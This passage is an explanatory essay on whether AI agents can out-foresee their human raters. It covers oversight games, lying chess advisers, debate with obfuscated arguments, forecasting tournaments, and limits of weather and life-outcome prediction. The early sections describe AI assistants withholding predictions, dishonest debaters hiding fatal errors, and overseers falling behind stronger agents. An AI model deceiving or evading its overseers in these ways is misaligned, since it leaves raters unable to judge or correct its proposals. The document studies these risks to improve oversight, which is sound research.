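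It is hard to make the assistant's errors independent of the adviser's when both are the same model. Suppose two forecasters each have an avoidable error of 0.09. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of their forecasts has an avoidable error of 0.045. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.081, and if the two forecasters are identical, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If both bus AIs wrongly learned from the same studies that fares have little long-run effect, the official will hear the same mistake from both and may take their agreement as confirmation.

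Even so, a mistake that the agent shares with its assistant doesn't add to the agent's foresight advantage, since the agent can't exploit a consequence it doesn't foresee. The city still gets a bad bus scheme, but training doesn't favour schemes that the agent knows are bad. A weaker assistant from a different developer might catch the shared mistake but miss consequences that only the stronger agent can foresee. Using both kinds of assistant would cover more cases than using either alone.

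### Advisers who may be lying

An assistant that shares the agent's aims is a worse problem than one that shares its mistakes. If the agent is trying to get its proposal approved and the assistant is a copy of it, the assistant may foresee the overcrowding but withhold the prediction. The official could consult several assistants, but would then have to work out which to believe.

Yudkowsky proposed testing this with chess, and volunteers on an online forum organised two games. In each, a weak player faced a computer opponent and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose.

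The weak player won the first game. The advisers were roughly 700 rating points stronger, but the two liars gave mostly good advice early to earn trust, and the computer blundered several times. The player finished the game 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. When the honest adviser recommended a poor queen move, a liar talked the player out of it, and the player made the best move instead. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found the idea too suspicious to follow.

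In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were stronger, rated about 1,900. On move 22, a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook. The opponent took the player's queen on the next move and won easily. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which gave the honest adviser little advantage over the liars.

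Two games are very weak evidence, and the beginner also struggled with chess notation and didn't know there were two liars. Some forum members replied that confusion and time pressure are part of the real problem, since officials will be confused and busy too. The difference between the games fits the idea that honest advice becomes harder to recognise as the gap in skill widens. Computer opponents made the test easier in one respect, because they don't set traps for a particular person.

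### When both sides improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how such contests change with capability. They had language models play four games in which one model oversees and another tries to get past it, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings work as in chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

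1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general capability, measured by how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models. They propose that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general capability, and levels off when the model can't play any better.

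The slopes of those lines matter for the argument that both sides improve together, because an assistant can keep pace with the agent in general capability and still fall behind at overseeing it. Suppose the two start level, and each point of general capability adds half a point to the assistant's skill at overseeing and a full point to the agent's skill at getting past it. After both have gained 400 points of general capability, the assistant is 200 points behind in the game, and its chance of success has fallen from 50% to 24%.

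In three of the four games, greater capability helped the overseer more than the opponent. One of these was a debate in which two models argued for different answers and a third judged them. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In the fourth game, which involved reviewing code, capability helped the opponent more.

The starting levels were less encouraging. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successfully overseeing an agent 400 points more capable than the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the agent's answers about ten times in eleven. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each successfully overseen model becomes the trusted overseer of a slightly stronger one. The chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. Intermediate steps make each gap smaller, but every step has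 to succeed, and three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time.

These games are only loosely comparable to rating a bus scheme, because the debates were about questions with known answers and nobody had to forecast anything. A developer can also avoid the 400-point gap in general capability by using a copy of the agent as the assistant. The results are mainly a reason not to rely on an assistant that is several generations old just because it seems more trustworthy.

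### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate is the best-developed plan for using equally capable AIs against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue about a question or a proposed action in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole proposal. If the bus adviser's opponent says the buses are full and the adviser denies it, the official only has to check the occupancy records. The paper's mathematical results suggested that a judge could decide questions far too hard to work out alone, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

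Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people in all the roles, using physics questions about things like melting icebergs and a ball on a string. They changed the rules repeatedly to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but none of the changes stopped one trick. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and although both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

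Their simplest example concerns a number known to have prime factors but too large for anyone to factor. A dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could always say which one would be able to factor the number. So the opponent can only tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

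Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 200 steps are wrong, the same 20 checks would expose a false conclusion about 99% of the time. A judge can therefore trust a long argument if its conclusion would still hold after a few errors, but many honest arguments aren't like that. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest answers to their physics questions, they had written about 30 steps and completed less than half the argument, so even small doubts about each step would add up.

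Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded with different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something a person can judge.

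If a prover hides an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it can't reliably tell which probabilities are wrong, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can ensure this with computing power comparable to the prover's. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version.

However, some true arguments lose, because the estimator can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its claims. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when those probabilities shift a little, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Without stability, the rules still protect the judge from false arguments, but the judge will also reject correct ones. This failure is safe, but it brings back the problem of refusing good proposals.

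The adviser's calculation for the flat fare is unstable in this sense, because one wrong assumption about spare seats invalidates it. To win under these rules, the adviser would do better to offer several separate pieces of evidence, such as fare studies, results from similar cities and a trial on two routes, so that the forecast still holds if one fails. The official would have to judge whether the pieces really are separate, because ten fare studies that all rely on the same old survey count as one.

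The guarantee also assumes that the two AIs have similar abilities. If the prover understands something that the estimator can't, it may be able to tell which probabilities are wrong and exploit them. So the result supports using an assistant as strong as the agent, but offers little assurance to a rater whose assistant is weaker. A prover can also exploit mistakes that people make consistently when they judge the final claims, by steering the debate towards claims they misjudge.

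Some sound predictions can't be defended in a debate. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. An adviser that has studied thousands of transport schemes may correctly predict that the flat fare will fail in this city without being able to explain why.

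## AI and human accuracy in forecasting tournaments

An official has less need of an AI adviser if it forecasts no better than the official does. Forecasting tournaments compare the accuracy of people and AI systems by asking both for the probabilities of future events and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. In 2024 the best people were clearly more accurate than the best AI systems. By late 2026 the two were about equally accurate, and the best AI systems had passed ordinary members of the public.

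Most of the evidence comes from two projects. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus runs FutureEval.

### How ForecastBench compares people and models

ForecastBench asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half of these are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the past year. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. No model can have read the answers during training, because the events haven't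 happened yet.

The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. A model could therefore get a better Brier score just by answering easier questions. To correct for this, ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. A market question counts as hard if the market price was far from the outcome, and a bad forecast on a hard question is penalized less. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

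Suppose an older model answered the 2024 questions alongside the superforecasters and scored 0.04 worse than they did. A newer model later answers different questions alongside the older one and scores 0.03 better. The newer model should be about 0.01 behind the superforecasters, even though it never answered the same questions as them. But this assumes the older model still forecasts as well as it did in 2024. If its knowledge went out of date and the statistics don't correct for that, the newer model will look closer to the superforecasters than it really is.

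### From a clear lead to likely parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model on the leaderboard, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The median forecast from the public, which had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, now ranked 22nd, behind several models.

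On this leaderboard, however, ForecastBench includes the current market price in each market question, and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying prices is a good way to win a tournament, but it wouldn't help an adviser forecast the effect of a new bus fare, because no market exists for that.

ForecastBench then let outside teams enter systems that used any tools they liked. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters' lead had fallen to 0.017. Two entries tied for second place. One, from xAI, averaged eight forecasts from an early version of Grok 4.20 that could search the web and run code. The other, from the company Cassi AI, broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news on each,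 and combined forecasts from several models.

Cassi's system also compared its forecast with the market price and had a model reconsider the forecast if the two were far apart. This step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' remaining lead.

Both posts extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. AI seems to have done so a few months early. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now also ranked above them on market questions, which no named entry had done before.

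"Likely parity" is the right phrase. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values show only that the data are too noisy to show which forecaster is better, not that the two are equally good.

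In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives later figures on the index that ForecastBench adopted in March 2026. The index equals 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The last column below converts the index back into a Brier score.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
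| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

Harford notes that all of these are closer to coin-flipping than to perfection.

### Professionals against bots

FutureEval has the advantage that people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* cover January to April 2026. Hobbyists, companies and Metaculus itself entered 173 forecasting programs, or bots, which answered 297 scored questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol. Metaculus also chose ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answered 99 of the same questions.

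The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. It chose those ten by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

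If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it p, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(b/p)

For example, if the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
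| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row.

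In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference had fallen to about 0.3%. The professionals have won every season, but in the last two their lead was far too small to be statistically significant.

The bots' scores got worse for much of the first year, although better models were coming out. The intervals for those four seasons overlap, so the decline may be noise, and Metaculus saw no clear trend at the time. The jump in 2026 is much too large to dismiss as noise. In April–June 2025, the bots were about 20 points behind, and a year later they were level.

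The professionals did somewhat better in individual rankings. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in the summer four of them did. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so a city's choice of AI forecaster matters a great deal. A typical hobbyist's bot is still much less accurate than the professionals.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which bots and people compete on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people finished first and second and a bot came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

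Bots did better still in the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, while the contest was still running. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring, but he cautions that these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

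Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, especially in a contest with hundreds of entrants, where the winner will usually have been lucky. Rankings also depend on who else takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants. Many of those people answered only a few questions, and 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 who forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

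### Whether better models forecast better

AI forecasts on ForecastBench have improved over time. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 almost two years later (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best score was improving by about 0.016 a year, and by 0.036 a year when models couldn't see the market price. Copying the market price hides progress, because a weak model that copies a good price scores nearly as well as a strong one.

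Time is a poor proxy for model capability, though, because search tools, prompts and methods of combining forecasts improved along with the models. Metaculus partly separated these effects by running 65 of its own bots, which used almost the same method with different models. In eight pairs, it compared a model's standard version with one that reasons longer before answering. The version that reasoned longer scored higher in all eight, a result as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row (1 in 256). GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it, on a scale where zero is the average for these bots.

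That is good evidence that using more compute when forecasting improves accuracy. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, so the results aren't fully independent. The comparison also doesn't show how accuracy changes with training compute, since both versions in each pair are the same model.

Newer models did not always finish higher. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 finished slightly behind GPT-5.1 and only just ahead of o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Their intervals overlap heavily, so the order could be due to chance. One prompt may also suit some models better than others. The strongest models could be approaching a limit on questions of this kind, but three models in one season are too few to establish such a limit.

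Accuracy also depends on "scaffolding", the software that searches for information and combines forecasts around a model. Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself, but it can't turn a weak model into a leading one. Scaffolding has also become more valuable. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots came second out of 96 in the spring of 2025 and 18th out of 173 a year later, behind entries with more elaborate systems.

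Part of the rise in AI accuracy therefore comes from capability, and part comes from using that capability better through scaffolding. This matters to the city because the official can buy scaffolding as easily as the adviser's developer can.

### Old baselines, easy data and lucky entries

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has published several criticisms of ForecastBench. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead of AI, but its main complaints are reasonable.

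One limitation of ForecastBench's comparison between AI and humans is that the human forecasts date from 2024. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters point out that every statistical step used to link the questions they answered then to today's questions adds uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also says that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

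The adjustment also makes the published numbers hard to compare across dates. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts and their advantage over an average forecaster hadn't changed. ForecastBench had revised its estimate of how hard the questions were, which lowered everyone's index. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between superforecasters and ordinary people in Harford's figures, so only scores from the same date can be usefully compared.

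The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. This round should remove the problem of old questions, but the superforecasters may use AI to make their forecasts. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If the superforecasters do so, the round will compare AI with people who have AI help, which differs from the 2024 comparison and is perhaps more useful.

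Good Judgment's second complaint is that many of the questions reward looking things up. Its *Not So Fast* mentions two "market questions", whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program with sports and climate databases has an obvious advantage on both. Clients are more likely to pay for answers to questions about new political crises, for which no such database exists.

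Good Judgment considers an AI's ability to do more research than a person an unfair advantage in a tournament. That is a fair objection to calling the AI a better judge, but an AI that reads more records than its rater still foresees more. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An official rating the flat fare is unlikely to spend a week reading ridership records, so the AI would have the same advantage in training.

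A leaderboard with many entries can also make its best system look better than it is. If a dozen systems are exactly as good as the superforecasters, chance will probably put some of them on top. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions. Some may have done so by luck, although 17 such results are harder to explain by luck than one. FutureEval largely avoids the problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team, which is a good reason to give its results more weight.

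At least one flaw in these comparisons puts AI at a disadvantage. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, so an AI that matches it is probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. This objection is weaker for systems like Cassi's, which combine several forecasts.

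### Beating the market price

*The copier line* found that 442 of 527 AI forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse on market questions than they would have by copying the market price they had been shown. None of the other 85 demonstrably beat that price.

Even a few statistically significant successes would have been weak evidence of skill. If 527 forecasters were all as skilled as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it at the usual 5% level by luck. The price in the question is also typically about ten days old by the deadline, so a system could improve on it by looking up the current price.

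Given this result, parity with superforecasters on market questions is limited evidence of a system's own forecasting skill, because the system can reach it partly by using the crowd's forecast well. Good Judgment says nobody has explored how much of the leading systems' success comes from this. FutureEval is again more informative, since the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

But a market is very hard to beat because it combines the judgement of many people who lose money when they are wrong. Hardly any rater has access to a market for the proposal in front of them. If bettors had put a good price on the flat fare, the official could use that price and would have little to fear from the adviser's foresight. Without such a price, knowing that the adviser can't beat a market is little help in judging whether it can beat the official.

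### A plateau or a crossing

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held so far. AI has caught up with teams of the best forecasters but hasn't shown a clear lead over them. The tournaments also cover sports, business and science, so they aren't an exact test of the prediction.

Almost every theory allows for parity between AI and the best human forecasters. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI should rise to about that level and then stop, whereas if foresight keeps growing with capability, AI should continue past it. Both theories predict the same score at parity, so reaching it would not show which is correct.

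*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI as equal to or better than top human forecasters on ordinary questions. "Equal to" fits the evidence better. Professionals are still nominally ahead on FutureEval, and the institute says the ForecastBench results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming humans.

The latest results are too uncertain to show whether the bot team's progress has stopped or barely slowed. The team improved by about one point between spring and summer 2026, far more slowly than in the year before. But the two seasons' intervals are wide enough that the true change could have been between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 8. A gain of 8 points in four months would roughly match the earlier pace.

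Extrapolating the trend in a straight line can't settle the question either. If scores keep improving by 0.016 a year, an AI that matches the superforecasters' score of 0.081 would reach a perfect score of zero about five years later. That would require every event on ForecastBench to be completely predictable. Progress must slow before then, but we can't tell from the trend whether the slowdown will start at 0.08 or 0.04.

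The human forecasters are also changing. If professionals use the latest AI in their research, they will improve whenever it does, and the two teams could stay level for years while both get much better. A chart of the bot team's score against the professionals would then look flat, even though the AI's lead over an unassisted person kept growing.

### The ordinary rater

Few raters are superforecasters. By Harford's figures, the best AI systems beat ordinary people's Brier score by about 0.04, half the adviser's advantage in the made-up bus example. The gap between these systems and one person is probably larger, because ForecastBench's score for the public has been based on the median of many people's forecasts.

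An official knows more about buses than the average person, but this may improve their predictions less than expected. Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts over two decades and found them barely more accurate than chance.

It is less clear that general models without tools have the same advantage. In Harford's figures, such models score slightly below ordinary people. A year earlier, Bastani and colleagues had several models ahead of the public, probably because those models could see market prices. Alexander thinks general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than seven index points, unless Alexander means models that can search the web. ForecastBench's plain models had no access to news. In Ming's Berkeley pilot, the average general model was well ahead of people working without AI, but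 the study was small.

Whether an agent in training foresees more than its rater may therefore depend on whether it can look things up. An agent with search tools and plenty of time to reason probably already has an advantage over an ordinary person who scores its proposals quickly, at least for events a few months away. It makes little difference to that rater whether AI stops at the level of the best forecasters or passes them, because the rater already predicts less accurately than the agent.

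Developers can't fix this by hiring better forecasters. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, and training may require scoring many proposals. An AI forecaster is cheap enough to consult on each one.

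## How much forecasting error no one can remove

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Whether it can do much better than them depends on how much of their remaining error is avoidable. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.10. If nearly all of that is unavoidable, no AI with the same information can beat them by much. If half of it is avoidable, an AI could eventually beat them by 0.05, which is slightly more than their lead over ordinary people.

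Nobody has measured how much of the error on forecasting tournament questions is impossible to remove. Meteorologists have come closest to measuring this for weather, because they can rerun a simulation with slightly different starting conditions and see how quickly the forecasts diverge.

### Two weeks of weather

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to study the regions between the tropics and the poles, where most people live. On each of six dates, they started ten forecasts from slightly different conditions and ran them for 20 days. In one set of forecasts, the starting conditions differed by about the uncertainty in present measurements. In the other set, the differences were a tenth as large.

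With today's uncertainty, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become no more alike than randomly chosen weather maps for that time of year. With a tenth of the uncertainty, they took 14 to 15 days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would therefore add only three to five days.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple equation fits the growth of the error surprisingly well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

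Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, and α is the rate at which existing errors grow. The term β represents error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, even if the starting conditions are almost perfect. If β were zero, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked by making the starting error small enough. With β above zero, the time taken to grow from a starting error ε₀ to a later error ε₁ is

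T = [ln((αε₁ + β)/(αε₀ + β)) + ln((1 − ε₀)/(1 − ε₁))] / (α + β)

which stays finite even when ε₀ is zero. The table uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.0008 per day, illustrative values that roughly reproduce the experiment.

| Starting error in wind speed | Days until the squared error reaches 90% of its maximum |
| --- | --- |
| Today's | 11.1 |
| Half of today's | 12.9 |
| A tenth of today's | 14.6 |
| None | 14.7 |

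After the first tenfold improvement, perfect measurements would add only a couple of hours.

The limit is much shorter for small patterns. Zhang and colleagues put it at less than three days for patterns under 200 km across and less than ten days for patterns under 1,000 km.

These figures depend on the assumption that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. A second model with a finer grid gave similar results, but the researchers could do only one pair of ten-day runs with it. The limit applies to the weather at a particular moment, but forecasters can predict some large-scale averages further ahead.

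By the usual standard, forecasts in the study were useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Forecasters could still extend the ten-day range by about half, but not double it.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit is much further away. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times.

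The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim ran a longer and more precise calculation. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, compared with about ten days for ordinary forecasts by the same standard.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors, so they may have brought the starting conditions closer to the truth. But they may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. In four-day forecasts, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu's by only 21%. Pangu could use only part of the adjusted data, which probably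 accounts for some of the difference. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments correct both measurement errors and flaws in GraphCast.

Adding the average adjustment to every forecast, which a forecaster could do without knowing the future, lowered the error by only 1–2%. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on hindsight. Even if the atmosphere is predictable for a month, an agent can't forecast it better using starting conditions that it can't find until the month is over.

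AI models may also be a poor guide to the atmosphere's own limit on predictability. Selz and Craig found that tiny errors grow too slowly in Pangu. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. Pangu comes in separate versions with different time steps. Small errors grew slowly in the version with 24-hour steps, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. They grew quickly in the version with one-hour steps, much as they do in physics-based models, but that version gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps.

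Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where they could control the training data. AI models trained only on coarse, large-scale data predicted the large-scale pattern about seven times more accurately than models trained on the full data, probably because they learned the average effect of small movements without the errors that come from simulating each one. So AI can forecast well partly because its training data leave out the processes that limit how predictable the real atmosphere is.

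Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the same slow growth may be realistic, because small-scale errors may barely affect large weather patterns. If so, the AI models are right to ignore them. Their experiment is a good reason to be less sure of the two-week limit for the largest patterns, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast beyond that limit.

### An extra day for hurricanes

Forecasts are still improving well inside the limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. On storms from 2023 and 2024, it gained more than 24 hours of lead time in predicting their paths, strength and extent of strong winds, an improvement that would have taken about a decade at the previous pace.

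The model uses a 28 km grid, much coarser than forecasters had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. Its advantage therefore seems to come from better use of the data rather than more detailed measurements. If so, the error it removed was already avoidable.

When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the two-year comparison.

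In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says that any one of these models can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted path or strength from one run to the next. The center's specialists decide which models suit a particular storm and blend them.

The forecast horizon can lengthen but stays finite, which limits how much further ahead the agent can predict than a rater. If a rater's forecasts are useful for ten days and the limit is fifteen, even a perfect agent can predict only five days further. The agent's lead will grow as its model improves, but more slowly near the limit. The rater can also catch up by using the same model, since Google DeepMind has released its code and weights for free.

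WeatherNext is a specialised system trained on weather records. Its success shows that some error was avoidable, but not that general capability removes it.

### Predicting a teenager's grades

Researchers can study how predictable children's lives are by giving many teams the same data and seeing how well the best team does, since no one can rerun a life from slightly different starting conditions. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one such test, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been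 evicted.

The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and kept back the others for testing. They scored the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions by R², which compares a model's squared error with the error from giving every family the average:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

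The best teams did only slightly better than a simple formula, and many did worse. The formula used only the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the same outcome (or something close to it) measured at age nine. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and averaging them helped little.

With these data, even the best model predicted only slightly better than anyone using the four-variable formula could. An unaided social worker might do much worse than the formula, but the Challenge didn't test human judgement. It also took place in 2017, long before today's language models.

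A model with a low R² can still make useful predictions, particularly about rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, while in 21% the child's main caregiver had been laid off, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 22% risk of eviction to a tenth of the families and about 4% to the rest. A housing charity would find that very useful, yet the model's R² would be only 0.05.

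### What the best model missed

The low scores don't show whether the outcomes were unpredictable or the teams had missed something. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to look for the reasons. They chose many of them because the child's grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. They divide the model's error into irreducible error, which here is the variation in grades among children who look identical in the data, and "learning error", which is the avoidable error in the bus example.

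Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl's grades fell. A boy who attended school online moved from the dining room to the basement for one term and played video games there. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. His grades recovered after he moved back upstairs.

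Other relevant facts already existed when the researchers collected the data. The survey had no question about the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school every morning. Another girl had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

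An AI that interviewed the families could have learned about the neighbour and the fights, but not about a death that hadn't happened yet. The extra facts would remove some error that had looked irreducible, as with the occupancy records in the bus example.

Each new question can lower the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more ways to learn a false pattern. The teams had only 2,121 families with known grades to learn from. Even if every question had a yes-or-no answer, 12,942 questions would allow 2^12,942 combinations of answers, so almost every family is unique. Outside knowledge about which facts matter would help, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts have such knowledge about how lives unfold. An AI might acquire it from other sources, but nobody has shown this for the Fragile Families data.

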